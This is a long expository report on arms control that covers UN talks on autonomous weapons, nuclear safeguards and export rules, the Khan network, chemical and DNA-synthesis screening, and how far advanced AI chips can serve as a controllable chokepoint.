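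By December 2025 the experts had a substantial draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the kind of target in advance. The draft would forbid using such a weapon where commanders cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Under the draft, commanders should be able to switch the weapon off, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by learning during use.

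This is a detailed code of conduct and lacks the simplicity of "no gas". It has no provision for inspections, though it calls on states to carry out legal reviews of their own weapons. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a clearer line in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026): a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. That rule would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, which is a lawful target but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

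The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what was removed to reach that consensus. Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cutting references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability and reliability. Türkiye accepted the report but maintained that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, it added that nothing in the text should limit research and industry or require anyone to share source code.

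Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiating a treaty, a majority of the convention's members. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call for negotiations, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Russia's delegate disagreed, seeing no convincing case for new restrictions and big advantages in the weapons themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

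The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had unsuccessfully proposed starting treaty negotiations. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

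Trouble was predictable from Scharre and Lamberth's factors, because armies value these weapons, outsiders cannot see the software, and many countries can build them. But the delay was also a choice. Between 2024 and 2026 the experts met formally for just 30 days, under a rule that let any single government slow the talks.

States could leave that forum, as they did over mines. In October 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and they signed it fourteen months later. A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow the same route, or go through the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. But Russia and the United States, which are developing these weapons, might not join.

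### Acting before armies depend on a weapon

Even fourteen months could be too long if AI produces new weapons quickly. Supporters of treaties answer that diplomats should start earlier. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. A laboratory's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Their article, published in July in Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine, announced an initiative to bring governments, AI companies and security experts together to shape the technology while they still have choices.

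A government gives up a weapon more easily before its army has come to rely on it. Lamberth and Scharre list pre-emptive limits that worked, including those on blinding lasers, environmental warfare and nuclear weapons in space. Project Ploughshares is less hopeful, saying that most bans came only after a weapon's effects had been seen in war and that blinding lasers are a major exception. The two also disagree about biological weapons, which Lamberth and Scharre count as a pre-emptive ban and Project Ploughshares as a response to wartime use.

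Acting early also means acting with less knowledge. In 1907 diplomats banned the bombing of "undefended" cities because they did not foresee how little any defence could do against bombers. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early rules work best when they concern a weapon's intended effect and leave out technical details that may change. They also favour small agreements that are easy to accept, and suggest rules for encounters between uncrewed ships, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent incidents at sea.

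Shaw and colleagues' answer to the problem of speed goes beyond rules for a single weapon. It depends partly on controlling a chokepoint, because releasing a powerful model could affect many weapons at once and only a few companies decide whether to release one.

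## How well controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials have worked

States have guarded plutonium and highly enriched uranium for more than half a century, using international inspectors and several layers of export rules. Chokepoint control is most likely to work for these materials. Chemical precursors and made-to-order DNA are harder to control because many more people have a legitimate use for them.

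### Why fissile material is the hard step

More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235, which can, makes up about 0.7%. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors need uranium that is 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 90%.

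The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. The used fuel is intensely radioactive, so a reprocessing plant has to dissolve it behind heavy shielding to extract the plutonium.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) says that designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple once a state has weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation. But the owner of centrifuges that make reactor fuel can rearrange them to make weapons-grade uranium. Governments that want nuclear power therefore cannot simply ban centrifuges, and have to keep checking how their owners use them.

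### How safeguards work

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Operators keep accounts for each part of a plant, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, test those accounts with a simple sum called the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

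If a store starts the year with 100 kg of material, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should end with 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. When the material comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the unaccounted amount should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In plants that process liquids and powders, the amount is rarely exactly zero because every measurement has some error.

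Seals and cameras monitor containers between inspectors' visits. If a seal is intact and the video shows nobody approached the container, inspectors do not have to measure its contents again. During visits they count and weigh items, measure radiation, take samples for laboratories, and compare the building with the state's declared design. Inspectors make some visits at short notice and choose some items at random, so that a cheat cannot know what they will check.

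The IAEA judges losses against a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for waste during manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
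| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times determine how quickly inspectors need to notice a theft. Baker reports that inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and that the agency aims for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive materials from declared plants. Even a monthly visit could come too late, since a prepared state might need only one to three weeks to convert plutonium compounds. Critics also think modern enrichment is too fast for the current schedule.

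### What a large plant cannot measure

Material accounting is weakest at large plants that process plutonium. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The IAEA expects the material balance at such a plant to be uncertain by about 1%, a figure based on operating experience in the 1970s. One per cent of 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the operator calculated the balance only once a year, inspectors could not tell whether an apparent loss of 80 kg was a theft or a measurement error.

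The 1% is a standard deviation, which describes the typical size of an error. If errors follow a bell curve, the plant's books would be off by more than 80 kg in about one year in three even if nothing was stolen. Suppose inspectors raised an alarm only when the apparent loss exceeded 132 kg, which would limit false alarms to one in every twenty years without a theft. A theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. For the chance to reach 90%, a thief would have to take about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities.

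Checking the material against the records every month would help. With the same 1% error, inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a sudden loss of about 20 kg. But somebody who took a little each month could stay below that amount and still collect enough for a bomb.

Losses are harder to detect at larger plants. A German plant at Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, produced only about 300 kg of plutonium a year. By the same arithmetic, inspectors there could have expected to notice a loss of about 9 kg, close to one significant quantity. An early American study in the files of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that better plant design would let inspectors meet their goals for slow diversion at a plant handling 1,500 kg a year, but that a plant handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg would need some further capability. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can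 Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, for both technical and political reasons.

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the people who planned safeguards for Rokkasho always recognised that measurements alone could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity, so they added more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Inspectors planned smaller checks about every ten days because nobody can sample every tank at once. During testing, they found that air bubbles were distorting the readings in the tank where the plant first measures dissolved fuel accurately, and the operator had to cut away parts of the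 tank's fittings at great expense.

These extra layers make theft much harder, because a thief would have to escape detection by the cameras and sensors as well as the accounts. They also make safeguards expensive and dependent on good staff. Ehinger and Johnson think well-trained inspectors watching the plant were the most valuable resource, even with all the equipment. The American consultants of 1946 had doubted that able people would want such a job.

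Safeguards have done well at declared sites. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The worst failures involved hidden sites, above all in Iraq before 1991. In response, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. Baker found no known major failures where the protocol applies, though there have been few known attempts to cheat it.

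### Export rules and the missing production ban

Safeguards track nuclear material, but they do not stop anyone from selling a country the equipment to make more. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which it called peaceful, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for civilian research. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in London in November 1975 and now has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Members agree on lists of goods to control and normally require buyers to put all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. They also promise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own laws.

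Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can also make exceptions. In 2008 they exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, although India's 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

Researchers disagree about whether tighter export rules would stop a determined state. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes all known cases of proliferation as export control failures because materials and technology from foreign suppliers played a prominent part in them, which suggests that better enforcement could help. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the technical barrier has largely gone. He studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and once-secret American and British government studies, and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without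 foreign help or any material that exporters can control.

Both views could be right; states have often bought what they could have learned to make, because buying is quicker. If Kemp is right, export controls can still delay a programme but no longer determine whether it succeeds. He thinks governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

The existing rules also leave out the countries with the most weapons material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to open their weapons plants to inspectors, and the four other nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty. The proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, which Pakistan has blocked for years, would fill part of this gap.

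Pakistan objects that a ban on future production would let countries keep their existing stocks, which it believes would lock in an advantage for India. It wants the treaty to cover those stocks too, which other nuclear powers have resisted. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich draws the general lesson from the history of nuclear controls that governments adopted the measures states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

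### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how a chokepoint can fail when somebody copies the technology. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that was helping to develop centrifuges for Urenco. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes how British, Dutch and German partners founded Urenco in 1971 to sell uranium enrichment. Khan went home in the mid-1970s with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that made the parts. He then led Pakistan's enrichment programme, whose agents bought much of its equipment in Europe.

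From the 1980s, Khan and his associates also sold centrifuge technology. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces how it spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya also received a bomb design.

Khan's network got around export controls by moving production. A workshop in Malaysia, which did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made centrifuge parts for Libya, and traders in Dubai handled shipments. In October 2003 Western governments had the ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of these parts on board. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

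These customers bought the means to make their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so they did not need to steal any from a plant under inspection. Those means are much harder to count than the material itself. But buying them did not guarantee success. Libya had designs, parts and money, but never got a working enrichment plant. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says Libya's own political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have held it back.

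Carl Robichaud, a specialist in nuclear policy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that controls worked surprisingly well even against Khan. That is fair judging by how many countries got the bomb, but too generous about centrifuges, which suppliers plainly lost control of.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. A secret study from his defence secretary had named eight likely candidates, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might develop nuclear weapons. Only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa did, according to Asterisk, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

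This is an impressive record, but controls on material are not the only explanation for it. Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. The United States promised to defend many of its allies if they did without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Sanctions and the threat of attack made cheating riskier. In time, many leaders also came to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate.

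Kemp's history of centrifuges supports the view that restricting access to the technology was not the main barrier to nuclear weapons. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and most of them, including Italy and Sweden, never used them to build a weapon. If access had been the main barrier, many of these countries should have gone on to build bombs.

Statistical studies have tried to separate the treaty's effect from these other causes. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a summary of thirteen of them. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies disagree partly because very few countries have ever built nuclear weapons and researchers often do not know when a secret programme began or ended, so reclassifying one or two cases can change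 a result.

A deeper difficulty in judging the treaty's effect is that countries choose whether to join. A government that never wanted the bomb loses little by signing, so it will look like a success for the treaty even if the treaty did nothing. Another government may want the bomb but sign under pressure from its allies, then find that inspections make a secret programme too risky. A third may sign sincerely but have later leaders who regret it. The treaty restrained the second government and perhaps the third, but the three cases are hard to tell apart because their records look much the same and leaders who want the bomb have strong reason to hide it.

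Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the best-known attempt to solve this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances. Then they matched members with non-members that looked very similar and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. Members had an estimated 1.14% chance of doing so in a given year, about one-sixth of the 6.65% chance for non-members.

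Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure. If members already wanted the bomb less than the similar-looking countries that stayed out, matching would overstate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that only a large hidden difference of this kind would reverse their result. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may never be settled. The estimate is good evidence that the treaty restrained some states, but weaker evidence of exactly how large the effect was.

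The study also provides little evidence about which part of the treaty accounts for the result. Members accept safeguards on their material, publicly promise not to build weapons, and gain access to civilian technology. The study compares membership with non-membership, so supporters of bans on particular weapons can cite the result with almost as much justification as supporters of chokepoints.

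Research on nuclear trade suggests that denying the most sensitive technology makes some difference. In 2009 Matthew Kroenig found that countries that received sensitive help, such as assistance with enrichment or reprocessing, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann reported in the same year that even ordinary civilian cooperation agreements were associated with a higher risk of weapons programmes. Both studies have a selection problem, because a country that wants the bomb will look harder for help, but their findings fit the history of the Khan network.

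### Controls on chemical precursors

Chemical weapons need ingredients that industry also uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different rules. The first contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medicine and research into protection against chemical weapons. The second covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, including one used in some inks that can also be made into mustard gas. The third covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

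Companies that handle more than set amounts of the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention must report them through their governments. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention, can then visit to check the reports. Member states may not sell chemicals on the convention's second list to non-members, and must get a promise of peaceful use before selling non-members chemicals on the third list.

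Australia called the first meeting of the Australia Group in 1985, after United Nations investigators had found that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had obtained much of what it needed to make them through ordinary trade. The group now includes 42 countries and the European Union. Its members agree on lists of precursors, germs and equipment that need an export licence. They also tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that a buyer cannot just go to another member country.

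These controls have had serious failures. Syria built up a large chemical arsenal with the help of imported chemicals, and in 2014 the British government said that British exports from the 1980s had probably been used to make Syrian nerve agents. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway after buying ingredients through companies it controlled. The cult failed to make the large quantities it wanted, and the impure sarin killed far fewer people than it had hoped. These difficulties fit the Office of Technology Assessment's forecast for nerve agents.

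Lists of controlled chemicals also leave out some that can be used as weapons. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining the convention in 2013, but its forces later used chlorine, which is on none of the three schedules because water treatment and industry need so much of it. The convention's general ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons made those attacks illegal, but no control on supply could have prevented them. Members did not add the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules until 2019, the year after Russian agents used one in the English city of Salisbury.

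The greatest success against chemical weapons came from the treaty that bans them. In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Precursor controls may have made it harder for other countries to start an arsenal, but no study comparable to Fuhrmann and Lupu's has measured how much.

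### Screening orders for DNA

Dangerous germs grow in nature and reproduce, so biology has nothing quite like enriched uranium. The closest candidate for a chokepoint is synthetic DNA. Researchers send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. This matters for security because scientists can rebuild some viruses from their genetic code without a sample.

A DNA synthesis company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If software finds a worrying match, an expert reviews the order and checks whether the customer has a good reason for it. The company may then supply a vaccine laboratory but refuse an unknown buyer with no institution. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, commits its members to this kind of screening and has estimated that they hold about 80% of the world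 market.

Membership is voluntary, so a buyer whom one company refuses can look for another that does not check. Even companies that do screen can miss dangerous orders. In a test that researchers at MIT described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the spot, and the safety of those machines depends on the checks that manufacturers build into them.

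Artificial intelligence also makes screening harder, because screening depends on recognising sequences that resemble known threats. AI design tools can propose proteins that may work like a natural toxin but have a rather different sequence. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere tested this in a paper published in *Science* in October 2025. They used such tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, and ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening programs.

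The programs missed many of the variants. The researchers told the developers privately, and improved software then caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so the test does not show how many of the designs would have been dangerous. The quick repair is encouraging, but it protects the public only where companies install the new software, and designs from the next generation of tools may be harder to detect.

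Legal requirements have developed more slowly than screening software. A 2024 American policy required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 90 days, but they had not published a new version by the end of the year. At the start of 2026, the United States had no law requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill early that year that would require this. The European Commission had proposed a similar requirement for the European Union in December 2025, as part of a wider law on biotechnology.

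A legal duty to screen DNA orders would close the easiest gap by stopping careless companies from avoiding a cost that honest ones already bear. It would still work mainly against individuals and small groups, because a state with a good laboratory can make its own DNA or grow a natural germ.

### Where control held and where it leaked

Controls have worked best on materials that inspectors can weigh and that few plants can produce. Even for these materials, controls worked alongside strong political reasons not to build weapons. Italy and Sweden could have gone further toward building nuclear weapons but did not, while North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

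Designs and equipment leaked much more easily than material did. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the government has some chance of noticing because its stock shrinks. Khan copied Urenco's designs without reducing its stock, and the designs were still attracting new customers decades later.

The number of suppliers also matters. Khan needed several firms and middlemen to deliver a centrifuge plant, which gave intelligence agencies several chances to catch him. Somebody ordering dangerous DNA may need only one careless company. Chlorine is so common that organising a group of its suppliers would not be useful.

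Governments have usually tightened controls only after a failure. The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed India's nuclear test, the Australia Group followed Iraq's gas attacks, and the Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme. Nuclear programmes usually take years, so governments had time to learn this way. The repair of DNA screening software shows that a technical fix can come faster, at least when researchers find the weakness before an attacker does.

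## Whether advanced AI chips can serve as a chokepoint

Advanced AI chips resemble plutonium in some ways that make them easier to control. They are physical objects, few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. But they are also ordinary merchandise with buyers in many countries, so they meet the three tests for a chokepoint to different degrees. A few firms control the supply, but officials have often failed to notice diversions, and a rival needs fewer chips for the same result as AI developers learn to use them more efficiently.

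### Who controls the supply chain

Chipmaking starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's best chips. Each processor also has high-bandwidth memory beside it, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

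Nvidia designs most AI chips, although Google's designs are a growing alternative. Large cloud companies install the chips in data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Its report *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) describes how far behind China is in making chips.

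| Step | Who leads | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Cannot buy the most advanced machines, and is unlikely to make its own before 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT is about two generations behind |
| Chip design | Nvidia | Huawei leads several Chinese designers |
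| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, against 72% for the United States |

Control is tightest at the start of the chip supply chain, where governments have to supervise only one company to keep the best lithography machines out of a country. Keeping finished chips out requires tracking millions of them through cloud companies, server makers and resellers. Limits on machines can hold back a country's chip industry for years, but they don't affect chips that others have already made and sold.

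### American export rules in 2026

The United States tightened its 2022 chip controls in October 2023 and restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Its policy has since changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The department lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

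In January 2026 the department set out terms for selling China better chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Under those terms, published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users. Eight months later the licensed chips were still not moving, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that in November President Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

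Officials have also been closing loopholes. In May 2026 they confirmed that any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever it is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On 16 November they issued a rule on remote access. Exporters will need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere that would give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies that report on their use.

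Nuclear suppliers try to keep would-be proliferators from getting any weapons material, whereas American chip policy now aims only to keep China behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that even this could fail if sales are large enough. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

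### How many chips get through

Smugglers had moved chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI compute but a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One started by adding up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest case was an alleged scheme by employees of the server maker Supermicro to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. The researchers then adjusted the total upwards for undetected smuggling, and downwards for false allegations and chips that never reached China. Their central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that a quarter of smuggling comes to light.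 These adjustments gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

The other way was to study the market inside China, where reselling these chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell, then added an estimate for chips bought without middlemen. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

Earlier estimates were lower but overlapped with this one. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The overlap is weaker confirmation than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of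 server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, illustrates how nuclear-style accounting might work for chips. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its data centres. A nuclear inspector would call the other 50,000 unaccounted for. Nobody has shown that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did. But chips can be counted individually, like fuel assemblies, so measurement error cannot explain a gap that large. Journalists reported the gap, as no international agency keeps such accounts for chips.

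The controls have therefore leaked badly but still have some effect. China has obtained hundreds of thousands of chips it was not supposed to have, but it still has a small share of the world's total.

### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, and its newest, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 at the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI. Huawei's output for the year equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power. David Feith, a former American security official who supports tight controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1 to 2% of American production.

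Even that output depends on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will use foreign memory that Chinese firms smuggled in or stockpiled before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei might make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia through 2028.

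Software is another handicap for Chinese chips. Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese company DeepSeek train a model on Huawei chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that Chinese developers can train models on domestic chips at extra cost, but will prefer Western ones when they can get them.

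China's memory makers are expanding quickly. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be up to twenty times its output this year, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers measured cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much electricity the chips could use. They used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside, and checked the power estimate against the size of the site's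 substation and backup generators.

The 7% figure compares two sites, not two countries, and Huawei is building another large campus at Wuhu. Still, it suggests that China is shorter of chips than of electricity. By the same measure, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill Horinger about eight times over.

### The same capability with fewer chips

Uranium enrichers cannot change how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs. AI developers keep reducing how much compute a given capability needs, by finding better training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and assumed that a model's place on it follows a simple formula:

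capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods used to train it. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share the same methods. The average value of *k* was 0.168. They also found that *b* had risen by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

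Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill takes 100,000 chips today. If the chips and the length of the training run stay the same, the number falls quickly:

| Years from now | Efficiency rises 3× a year | 6× a year | 9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,333 | 16,667 | 11,111 |
| 2 | 11,111 | 2,778 | 1,235 |
| 3 | 3,704 | 463 | 137 |

The middle column uses Ho and colleagues' central estimate, and the faster rate comes from their alternative calculation, which looks only at the models with the best methods. The slower rate comes from an earlier study. At the sixfold rate, the skill would need fewer than 750 chips after about two years and nine months, putting it below the threshold in the November rule. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price in some of the smuggling cases, the hardware would cost about $12 million after three years, down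 from $2.5 billion.

The sixfold rate is uncertain. Across the three Llama families, Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that progress depends heavily on scale. An earlier study estimated about 22,000-fold progress over ten years, but for very small training runs the gain may have been only twentyfold. One H100 could finish those runs in seconds, so the lower figure is little reassurance about a group with several hundred chips. More important for regulators, most of the measured gains came from one design change, the switch to the "transformer" that modern language models use. Another such change could make a limit obsolete even if it had looked safe for years.

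Regulators can respond by lowering the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either monitor a large share of the world's compute from the start or keep expanding what they monitor. Either choice weakens the appeal of a chokepoint. Lowering the limit from 100,000 chips to 460, for example, would extend the rule from a few giant companies to many ordinary businesses and universities.

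### Why the leaders still want more chips

Models need less compute every year, but companies keep buying many chips because they use the freed compute to build more capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and would be roughly 3,000 times greater by 2030 if that continued. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months.

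More chips also help after training, because they let a company run a model for longer on a hard problem or run many copies at once. A group that managed to train a capable model on 460 chips would not have enough chips to run a large research programme with it. That limit matters if the danger comes from thousands of AI copies working on new weapons, but much less if one good answer from the model is enough.

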